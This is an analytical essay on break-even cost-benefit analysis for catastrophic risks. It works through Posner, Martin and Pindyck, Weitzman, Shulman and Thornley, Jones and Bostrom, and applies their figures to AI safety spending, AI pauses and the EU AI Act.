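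Parson agrees that all four risks deserve more attention, but he thinks this conclusion rests on separate arguments about each risk rather than on the general method. One reason the method doesn't support it is that Posner compares total spending with the total expected loss. As with the $75 billion for counterterrorism, this comparison doesn't show how much the next dollar would achieve. The right amount to spend is zero if no measure can prevent a disaster, however large the expected loss, and it may be far below the expected loss if a cheap measure removes the whole risk.

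Suppose that spending E leaves a yearly probability of catastrophe P = k ÷ E^a, where k is a constant and a measures how strongly spending reduces the probability. Society does best when E ÷ loss equals a × P. Posner's comparison of E ÷ loss with P is therefore exact only if a is 1, meaning that doubling the budget halves the risk. If a is 0.1, society should spend only a tenth of the expected loss. Parson accepts this error because the two numbers are very far apart. For the two-kilometre asteroid, the budget would be about 30 times too small even if a were 0.01.

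For the other risks, Parson's criticism is more damaging. Reducing the danger of bioterrorism depends less on money than on police powers and limits on research, and Posner drops his method when he discusses those measures. Inverse cost-benefit analysis can suggest that society should do more, but it can't show how much more or what society should do more of.

### Multiplying a small risk by everyone

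In Posner's table, the deaths of a quarter of humanity count as a $3 quadrillion loss, but the deaths of everyone count as only $600 trillion, because he cut the value of a life a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. Under that rule, someone who would pay $5 to remove a risk just above one in a million would pay only 5 cents to remove one just below it. Parson finds none of Posner's arguments for the cut persuasive.

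The better-founded worry is that the value per unit of risk can't stay the same as the risk grows, because income limits what people can pay. At a constant $10 million per statistical life, a person would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, $1 million to remove a one-in-ten chance and $10 million to escape certain death, but few people have that much. According to Parson, the value is roughly constant in standard models of choice only for risks below about one in 1,000.

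Multiplying $10 million by 330 million Americans gives $3.3 quadrillion, around a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year. Nobody could pay that much to prevent a catastrophe. The same problem appears if the top of Parson's range for bioterrorism is right, because the expected loss would then be $10 trillion a year, most of what the United States produced when Posner wrote.

The analyst only has to add up what people would pay for the change in risk that a measure brings. At $1,000 each for a one-in-10,000 cut, the total is $330 billion, and she doesn't need to believe that anyone would pay $3.3 quadrillion. This works even for a disaster that would kill everyone, as long as it is unlikely enough that each person's risk changes only slightly, so it fails for a measure that removes, say, a 10% chance of extinction.

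An analyst can also express deaths as a fall in consumption, meaning everything people spend on goods and services. Nobody can give up more than 100% of consumption, so this method respects the limit on income. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2021) uses it to estimate that people would give up 10% or more of their annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. Martin and Pindyck's earlier work treated a chance of death as equivalent to losing at least five times that share of consumption, so a pandemic that killed 3.5% of people would be equivalent to a fall of at least 17.5%. A simple fivefold conversion can't extend to extinction, because a death toll of 20% would already equal the loss of all consumption.

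### Paying for one catastrophe makes the next one dearer

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* why a measure may pass a break-even test on its own and still be a bad purchase if society also has to pay for others. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that a project is too small to change how rich society is. But preventing a global catastrophe may cost several per cent of everything people consume, and each such sacrifice leaves them with less, which makes the next one more painful.

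In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of consumption both today and at that date. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so the same loss of consumption reduces welfare more when people are poorer.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
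|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each measure looks worthwhile on its own, because society would pay up to 40% of consumption to avert one catastrophe while the other remained. But it would pay only 60% to avert both, not 80%, and it does best by averting just one. The second threat also makes averting the first more valuable, since society would pay only 33% if it faced just one catastrophe. The other threat makes future people poorer, so they would miss the lost consumption more.

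Martin and Pindyck then allow for catastrophes that strike at random and more than once. For each one, w is the largest share of consumption that society would give up for ever to avert it, and τ is the share it would actually have to give up. They convert both into changes in welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The number η is the degree of risk aversion, which governs how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At η = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them, and at η = 4, 16 times. Society should choose the set of catastrophes for which

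(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

is largest. Martin and Pindyck summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply".

Suppose the first of three catastrophes has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, and the other two each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. Averting only the first gives 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33, the best result for any single catastrophe. Averting all three gives 1.37, but averting only the second and third gives 2.2 ÷ 1.56, or 1.41, the best result of all. A government that started with the catastrophe with the best individual result and then worked down the list would miss this combination.

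Many small catastrophes can cause the same problem. If averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert only 17 of them at η = 2, and only six at η = 4. Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real threats, using figures they call rough. At η = 4, people would give up 7.9% of consumption to avert bioterrorism, and averting it would cost only 3%. Yet the best policy is to avert pandemics, nuclear terrorism, floods and a climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism.

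This is a serious objection to judging very large programmes one by one, but it matters much less for the measures governments usually consider. If society has already averted one catastrophe, the B of the next must exceed its K multiplied by 1 plus the first one's B. In Martin and Pindyck's figures, eliminating pandemics has a B of about 2 at η = 4, which triples the B that the next measure needs. Removing only 5% of the pandemic risk has a B of 0.1, which raises it by a tenth. The ordinary test works well enough when the whole list of measures is small relative to the economy, and at η = 1 it works at any size.

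### Losses without a limit

Break-even analysis gives no useful answer if the loss is infinite, because the break-even probability is then zero and every measure passes. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this problem can arise even if no one assumes an infinite loss at the start, a result he called the dismal theorem. It depends on how fast extreme outcomes become less likely compared with how fast they become worse.

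If welfare is again −1 divided by consumption, losing 90% of consumption does about 10 units of harm, losing 99% about 100, and losing 99.9% about 1,000. If the probabilities of these losses are one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and the pattern continues, each loss adds about 0.1 to the expected loss and the total grows without limit. Probabilities that fall this slowly form a fat tail. If each probability is instead a hundredth of the one before, the contributions are about 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the total stays close to 0.11.

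Weitzman argued that having to estimate the climate's variability from a limited record is enough to produce a fat tail, because allowing for errors in the estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. In his model, there is then no upper limit on what society should pay today for a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption.

Expected welfare can stop being finite with fairly ordinary numbers. In the working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2014) calculate when this happens at η = 2, with 2% growth and 2% discounting of future welfare. For expected welfare to stay finite, a catastrophe that destroys a quarter of consumption on average must not strike more than once every 12 years. If it destroys 40% on average, the limit is once every 50 years. They avoid the problem by assuming that catastrophes stay within these limits, which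 they consider reasonable for most of the events they have in mind.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied to Weitzman that the theorem needs special assumptions, notably that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. That assumption seems inconsistent with people's actual choices. Someone who drives to a cinema accepts a small extra risk of death for a modest pleasure, which would make no sense if death were an infinite loss. Economists can therefore use a welfare function that has a minimum value, or assume a minimum level of consumption. Weitzman suggested basing the consumption minimum on the value of a statistical life.

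A floor makes the answer finite but also largely determines it. In the fat-tailed example, stopping at a loss of 99.9% gives an expected loss of 0.3, while stopping at 99.9999% gives 0.6. An analyst who uses a floor should therefore show the break-even point for several floors.

Counting future generations can have almost the same effect as assuming an infinite loss. Suppose extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, and each counts for $10 million. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth $1 billion. Almost any measure would pass, including some that could also raise the risk. A system for deflecting asteroids would reduce the risk of an impact, but somebody might use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. When the loss is this large, the result depends on guesses about tiny changes in probability in each direction.

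### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley accept that most voters would reject a policy justified by the value of future lives. They argue that governments don't need that justification, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

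The risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance over a century at 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

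Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes vaccine research, a network to detect new pathogens in waste water, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe, which kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since 5 billion is at least five ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used, that is $1.27 trillion. They discount this at 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end, and get $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive.

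Their figures also give a break-even point for the package, though they do not calculate it. The last two rows of the table are based on the value of a healthy year of life instead of the value of a life, a method analysts often use for medical treatments.

| Assumption | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Cut needed to break even | Share of the decade's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans, $7 million a life | $646 billion | 0.062 points | 3.3% |
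| Only Americans alive now | $517 billion | 0.077 points | 4.2% |
| All Americans, $11.8 million a life, 3% discounting | $1.6 trillion | 0.025 points | 1.3% |
| $100,000 per healthy year | $412 billion | 0.097 points | 5.2% |
| $50,000 per healthy year | $206 billion | 0.19 points | 10.5% |

The argument avoids most of the difficulties with extreme losses. Each person's risk falls by about one in 1,800, small enough for the value of a statistical life to apply. The package costs about $40 billion a year, little more than a thousandth of American output, so it hardly affects what society can afford to do about other threats. The benefits in the second row go only to people alive now, which limits the size of the loss.

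The 0.1-point cut is a weaker point. Shulman and Thornley claim that, in a huge set of possible worlds that fit the present evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but they acknowledge that they haven't fully defended either figure. The baseline risk is also a judgement. If the true risk were a tenth of Ord's estimate, the package would have to remove a third of that risk to break even under the assumptions in the first row, and about 42% if only people alive now count.

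The case for the package looks weaker by the standards used for medical spending. At $50,000 per healthy year of life, a common American benchmark, the package as a whole must cut the risk by almost 0.2 percentage points to break even. Shulman and Thornley reply that this benchmark has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation and growth since the 1990s. That is a good reply, but a health department that uses the benchmark to reject treatments could still ask why catastrophes deserve a more generous one.

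The risk reduction needed to break even also differs greatly between parts of the package. About $300 billion of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise is for pandemics, and they round the total up to $400 billion. On the assumptions in the first row, the pandemic measures would need to cut the risk by about 0.046 percentage points. Ord's 3% a century is about 0.3% a decade, so they would have to remove roughly 15% of that risk, compared with 3.3% for the whole package. Shulman and Thornley point out that Ord's figure covers only existential catastrophes, so the chance of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people is higher and the required share lower. Their AI measures cost about a thirtieth as much as the pandemic measures, so they would need a much smaller risk reduction to break even.

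A measure also reduces risk by less when another measure against the same threat is already in place. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which safer research would halve the chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and early detection would halve the chance that an escape becomes an existential catastrophe. If the starting risk is 1%, either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but the second one adopted removes only 0.25. They use this example to argue that spending far beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports would reduce existential risk only a little further. Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would save too few living people to pass a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments fund these according to what citizens would pay for the sake of future generations. An average of $5 a year from each American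 would raise $1.65 billion a year.

For pandemics, the break-even calculation can also be done without estimating the risk of an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Pandemic measures costing $30 billion a year would break even if they cut the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to about 0.8%. An official who distrusts every estimate of extinction risk could fund them on that basis.

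## How much must an AI safety measure reduce risk to pay for itself?

An AI safety measure pays for itself if it cuts the yearly probability of a disaster by at least its yearly cost divided by the loss the disaster would cause. The table gives the required cut for three costs and three death tolls, valuing each death at $10 million and counting no other losses. The largest cost, $300 billion, is about 1% of US GDP, and the largest death toll is the entire US population.

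| Cost a year | 10,000 deaths ($100 billion) | 1 million deaths ($10 trillion) | 340 million deaths ($3.4 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 34 million |
| $1 billion | 1 percentage point | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3.4 million |
| $300 billion | three disasters a year | 3 percentage points | 1 in 11,000 |

A measure that costs $1 billion a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of a 10,000-death disaster by one percentage point, or averts one such disaster every hundred years. A measure that costs $300 billion a year would have to avert three a year, so spending that much is justified only if the disaster would be much larger.

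The risk cuts in the last column are tiny. The $3.4 quadrillion figure is usable here, though nobody could pay it, because each person's risk changes so little. If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, roughly Ord's 10% a century, a $1 billion measure breaks even by removing one part in 3,400 of that risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists guesses from more than 95% (the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky) to less than 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun). Even at 0.01% a century, the $1 billion measure would break even by removing about 29% of the risk. If the yearly chance were below one in 3.4 million, the measure would lose money even if it removed all the risk.

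### Jones's case for spending over 1% of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from Covid-19. Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and they cut back economic activity so much that output fell by nearly 4%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 0.3% risk is worth $30,000 a person, while 4% of output is about $3,400 a person. The cutback needed to remove about 11% of the risk to break even. Jones warns against relying on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

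He then applies the same reasoning to AI. Someone whose life is worth $10 million should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than the United States' annual output per person of $85,000. Spread over ten years, the $100,000 comes to about 12% of output a year. That would be the break-even price of a measure that removed the whole risk, so we also need to know how much of the risk spending can remove.

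Jones builds a model in which a single extinction risk arrives at the end of a period, and people spend a fixed share of their income until then to reduce it. He counts only the lives of people alive today.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in his simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one whole year's output | 50% | 0–99% |
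| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of output across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%.

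The zeros come from runs that combine a low risk with ineffective spending. Under Jones's condition, the best policy is to spend nothing if the product of three numbers is below one: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would remove, the number of years, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of output. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, in the baseline, but it would be 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

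### Checking the 15.8%

The baseline result fails an ordinary break-even test. Consumption per person is about $56,000 in Jones's figures, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $88,000. Each person's risk falls by a third of a percentage point. Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives, and discounting reduces it to about $6.8 million. The lower risk is therefore worth about $22,600, so people would pay almost four dollars for each dollar of benefit.

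The discrepancy seems to come from the units in Jones's March 2025 draft. The draft measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but its equation charges ten years of spending as if they were one. Someone who gives up 15.8% of consumption for ten years loses 1.58 years' worth, while the equation counts 0.158. Correcting this removes the 10 from the condition for spending nothing, and the baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3. (The exact formula gives 0.42, so the first dollar returns 42 cents.)

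With a ten-year period, the corrected answer for any risk is the draft's answer for a risk one tenth as large.

| Extinction risk with no spending | Best yearly share of output in the draft | Best share with all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | nothing |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |
| 1%, also valuing one future generation | 29.5% | about 5% |

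In a rough recalculation of the simulation, some spending is justified in about 15% of runs, instead of 67%. The abstract of Jones's published chapter repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of output a year can be justified in most cases. The table supports that conclusion for a risk of 5% or 10%, which were the median estimates, depending on the question, in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites. For a risk of 1%, the table supports it only if safety spending works much better than the baseline assumes.

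An AI safety measure might well pay for itself. In Jones's baseline, removing half of the removable risk takes a year's output, about $30 trillion. Shulman and Thornley thought that $400 billion could cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same money would cut the extinction risk by about 0.005 points, a reduction about 20 times smaller.

Before presenting his full model, Jones offers a rule of thumb that gives small budgets more effect. He supposes that spending 1% more always lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, which makes the first dollars far more effective than later ones. The formula from the discussion of Posner's method (yearly spending equals this responsiveness times the yearly risk times the loss) then gives 0.01 × 0.1% × $3.4 quadrillion, or $34 billion a year. That is about a tenth of a percent of output,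 and hundreds of times the roughly $50 million that the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, by an estimate Growiec and Prettner quote. At a 1% risk, then, the right budget could be nothing or $34 billion a year, depending on how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk.

### When the cost is the benefits of AI

Slowing or stopping AI might cost the government very little, but people would lose the benefits AI would have brought. If AI would add one percentage point a year to economic growth, a one-year delay would make output about 1% lower in every later year. Over 20 years, the loss would be about $6 trillion if economic growth roughly cancels discounting. To break even, the delay would have to reduce the chance that everyone in the United States dies by about 0.18 percentage points.

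Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) examines a much larger boost to growth, in which each year of using advanced AI permanently raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. The 10% gain is therefore worth the risk as long as the chance of extinction is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. If the chance is 2% a year, it is best to stop using advanced AI immediately.

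If AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, it is best to keep using it for a while. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, until further growth no longer justifies the risk. How soon that happens depends on the degree of risk aversion. With risk aversion of 1, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. With risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

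In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk, when it adopts the technology. The tolerable risk is then the break-even point, above which people are better off without the AI. Growiec and Prettner do a similar calculation, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does one for AI far more capable than people.

| Model | If all goes well, AI brings | Tolerable one-off risk of extinction |
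|---|---|---|
| Jones, risk aversion about 1 | 10% growth | 35% |
| Jones, risk aversion 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Jones, risk aversion 3 | 10% growth | 1.9% |
| Jones, risk aversion 2 | 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1 | 30% growth | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1.5 | 30% growth | 0.28% |
| Bostrom | remaining life of 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% |

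Bostrom gets his figure by comparing life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a superintelligence which does what people want would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A gamble with probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

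### Why the answers run from 0.28% to 97%

Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about what AI will give people. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer. When risk aversion is above 1, there is a limit to the welfare that consumption can provide, and Jones finds that at a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1%. Longer life has no such limit in his model. He describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both are chances of dying. This is why halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Bostrom's gain is almost entirely extra years of life, and in this simple version he counts the thousandth year as fully as the first.

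Growiec and Prettner leave longer life out of their main calculation, but this explains only part of why their results differ from Jones's. The rest comes from how they set the ceiling on welfare. Their welfare function is zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 1.5, they already have 99.5% of all the welfare that consumption could give them, so no amount of growth could justify a risk above about 0.36%.

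The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. With Jones's figure of $40,000 for a year's consumption, that values a year of life at $17 million, while Jones uses $250,000, based on people's actual choices. If Growiec and Prettner had used Jones's ratio of six and changed nothing else, their tolerable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. They write that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion and that applying these preferences to extinction is uncharted territory. Their 0.28% is weak evidence of what people would accept, but it shows how much one easily overlooked assumption can change a break-even point.

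Their willingness-to-pay figures use a risk aversion of 1, at which the value of a year of life is much closer to Jones's. They find that society should give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Like Posner's method, this assumes the money removes the entire risk. By the same formula, spending 1% of consumption a year for ever breaks even if it lowers the one-off risk by about 0.05 percentage points, a figure an official can use more easily than the 87.5%.

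Bostrom counts only people alive now, whereas Jones's model can also include future generations. In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight lowers the tolerable risk towards zero if AI brings only economic growth, because an endless future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight raises the tolerable risk above 90%, because they would live longer too. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed in that example, so the population also grows faster, but he still finds a large effect in a version without faster population growth.

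Bostrom's 97% has drawn the most criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong expects people to quote the paper as support for acceleration, although the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. A reply in the same thread defends studying one ethical view at a time, without claiming that this one is right. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula can also be the share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would then count as worthwhile, because the three survivors would gain enough years to raise the average. Few people who find the gamble tolerable would accept that version.

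### How much safer must a year's delay make AI?

Bostrom agrees that the choice is rarely between launching now and never launching. Most of his paper asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. His equation for the best launch date can be rearranged into a break-even point for one more year's delay:

required cut in risk = d × (1 − p) − m

Here d is the chance that a person alive today dies in the coming year, p is the present risk that the launch kills everyone, and m is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, about 0.07%. People who die during the delay lose the long life they might have had, but only if the launch would have succeeded, which is why the formula includes 1 − p.

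Bostrom sets d, the annual death rate, at a constant 2.5%, which gives a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. If the risk from AI is 20%, a year's delay has to cut it by 1.9 percentage points to break even. Safety research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year would cut it by two points in the first year, so a short delay is worthwhile. The best delay is about eight months. It is more than nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

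The result depends heavily on the constant death rate. Bostrom says 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. The rate for people alive today will rise as they age, but a decision about the next year or two should use the present rate.

| Present risk from launching | Cut needed from a year's delay, d = 2.5% | Cut needed, d = 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
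| 5% | 2.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

At the present death rate, the best wait in the example with a 20% risk grows from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less if the rate rises as people age. Bostrom's general advice to keep delays modest therefore depends on a simplification that overstates the deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of about three. Some of his other changes shorten the best wait, such as assuming that life after a successful launch would also be far better than life now.

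Counting future generations lowers the threshold again. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces AI risk by more than other threats to humanity's survival add in the meantime. Ord's estimates imply that those threats add about 0.07% a year, so a delay could break even by cutting AI risk by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept still larger risks.

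How much a delay improves safety also depends on when it starts. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build a system capable enough to be dangerous, because researchers can then study it directly. He would hurry to that point and then pause, typically for months or a few years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause that starts too early might therefore fail the break-even test even though a pause of the same length would pass it later.

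A pause can also make things worse, and Bostrom lists many ways it could. Development might move into military programmes or to less careful countries, or chips might keep improving so that progress jumps when the pause ends. A short pause might become a permanent ban. Suppose a year's pause would normally cut the risk by two percentage points but has a 30% chance of raising it by two points instead. The expected cut is then 0.8 points. At a present risk of 20%, the pause passes the test with the current death rate but fails it with Bostrom's.

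### Lives lost to the cost of regulation

Critics of AI regulation say that its costs can also cause deaths. *Important question*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's response to a White House draft memo on how federal agencies should use AI, argues that people with lower incomes spend less on health and safety, and estimates that every $75 million of cost causes about one death. A $1 billion rule would then cause about 13 deaths, and would do more harm than good if it prevented fewer than that.

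This test is much easier to pass than the usual one. At $10 million a life, a $1 billion rule has to save 100 people to break even, so any such rule that passes the usual test also saves far more than 13. Adding the 13 induced deaths to the cost would count them twice, because the $1 billion already covers whatever people would have bought with the money, including better health. In the Institute's example, a $1 billion rule saves 50 people. It passes the test for induced deaths but fails the usual one, because 50 lives are worth $500 million.

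The article also argues that the induced deaths grow over time, because three quarters of the $1 billion would otherwise have gone into investments earning 7% a year, while the cost that causes one death rises by only 2% a year. It concludes that the deaths would cancel out the 50 lives after about ten years, but a direct calculation from those figures gives about 33 years. The mechanism is still reasonable, and discounting future benefits, which agencies already do, is the standard way to allow for it.

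Delayed medical progress is a far more serious cost. About three million Americans die every year. If AI would eventually prevent just 5% of those deaths, a rule that delayed this by one year would lead to 150,000 more deaths, a loss valued at $1.5 trillion. To break even, the rule would have to cut the chance of everyone in the country dying by one in 2,300, which is about 1,500 times the cut needed for a rule that costs $1 billion and delays nothing. A week's delay would cost about $29 billion. An agency that counted only the developers' paperwork could miss nearly all of the rule's cost.

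Two adjustments make the rule easier to justify. Most people who die in a given year are old, so counting years of life instead of lives would give a smaller figure, perhaps much smaller. Many safety measures also need not delay medical uses. A requirement to guard a model against theft, for example, might cost money without delaying any drugs. Because the objection applies fully to a general moratorium but hardly to a security rule, an analyst should estimate the delay separately for each measure.

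### Official analyses of AI rules

No official analysis of an AI law or rule from 2024 to 2026 appears to have reported a break-even point. The Competitive Enterprise Institute complains that government analysts usually estimate only what businesses will spend to comply. Others can still use that estimate to calculate the break-even point.

The European Commission published cost estimates with its 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024. It expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 to bring an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, into line with the requirements, and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it. A company using the system might also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. For a system with one user, the total over five years would be €34,000 to €54,500.

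Screening job applicants is one of the high-risk uses. If a wrongful rejection costs an applicant €1,000, the rules break even if they prevent 34 to 55 wrongful rejections in five years, or about seven to 11 a year. An employer with 2,000 applications a year would have to make one fewer mistake for every 180 to 290 applications. A personnel manager could reasonably judge whether checks and human oversight would achieve that. If a death is valued at €10 million, the rules for medical systems whose failures can kill would break even if they averted one death for every 180 to 290 systems.

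These figures depend on the baseline, as they do for airports. If a careful employer already tests its software and has someone review the results, the law adds less cost and less benefit. A supplier with hundreds of customers can also spread its share of the cost across them.

The Commission's estimate covers only high-risk uses like these. It omits the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which bear most directly on catastrophe, because legislators added them after 2021. If those duties cost $100 million a year, they would have to avert one 10,000-death disaster every thousand years to break even, according to the table at the start of the section.

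## What evidence could show that an AI safety measure passes?

Break-even analysis is most useful when it lets officials rule something out, such as a counterterrorism budget that would have to prevent 300 Boston-size attacks a year to pay for itself. For measures against human extinction, the break-even point is so low that almost every measure passes.

Suppose a government is considering 20 AI safety measures that cost $1 billion a year each, and the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%. Each measure breaks even if it removes 1/3,400 of that risk. Experts might think that the best measure would remove 5% of the risk and the worst would remove none, but no study could distinguish a measure that removes 1/3,400 from one that removes none. Officials who assumed that every measure would break even unless a study showed otherwise would approve all 20.

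If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, the expected loss is $3.4 trillion a year, and society should buy many measures against it. But with an expected loss that large, an official can't reject a useless measure because of its price. To decide which measures to buy, she needs evidence that each one works and some idea of how well.

### How much risk can a measure remove?

A measure can't remove more risk than there is, or more than the part of the risk it addresses. These limits give

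cut in yearly risk = total yearly risk × share the measure addresses × effectiveness against that share

Suppose a rule would make developers protect their AI models from theft, at a cost of $1 billion a year. The total risk is 0.1% a year, 5% of it comes from stolen models, and the rule would remove a fifth of that part. (The 5% and the fifth are invented.) The rule would then lower the yearly risk by one in 100,000, which is worth $34 billion. A rule that prevented all theft would be worth at most $170 billion a year, because 95% of the risk has other causes.

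The total risk is the most disputed of the three numbers. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimates were 5% and 10%, and the mean was above 10%. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue for regulation in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* but accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability. The next table shows the theft rule's value at several estimates of the total risk, treating each as the probability over a century.

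| Total risk over a century | Close to the view of | Yearly value of the theft rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yudkowsky | $1 trillion |
| 10% | Ord, and the survey's higher median | $36 billion |
| 5% | The survey's lower median | $17 billion |
| 1% | – | $3.4 billion |
| 0.01% | LeCun | $34 million |

The rule breaks even at a total risk of about 0.3% a century, so it passes using the survey's median estimates and fails using LeCun's. If it cost $100 billion a year, it would break even only at a total risk of about 25% a century. Limiting the effect in this way makes the test useful again for expensive measures.

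An official who is unsure which expert to believe should average their estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. If she is choosing between Ord's 10% and LeCun's 0.01%, she should reject the $1 billion rule only if she thinks Ord's figure has less than about a 3% chance of being right. It is therefore hard to justify rejecting a cheap measure unless she is nearly certain that the high estimate is wrong.

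She can also add up the claims for different measures, as one can with DHS rules aimed at the same kind of attack. If five measures are each supposed to remove 30% of the total risk, the claims add up to 150%, so some of the measures must overlap or some of the claims must be wrong.

### Measures that make things worse

Jones's model assumes that safety spending can only lower the risk. If a measure might also raise it, the expected effect is

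expected cut = (1 − q) × cut if it works − q × rise if it backfires

where q is the chance that it backfires. With a 30% chance of an equal rise, as in the earlier example of a pause, the theft rule would still be worth about $14 billion a year. A modest chance of harm does far more damage if the harm would be larger than the benefit.

| Rise if it backfires, relative to the cut if it works | Highest chance of backfiring at which the $1 billion rule passes | The same if the rule cost nothing |
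|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.5% | 50% |
| Three times as large | 24% | 25% |
| Ten times as large | 8.8% | 9.1% |

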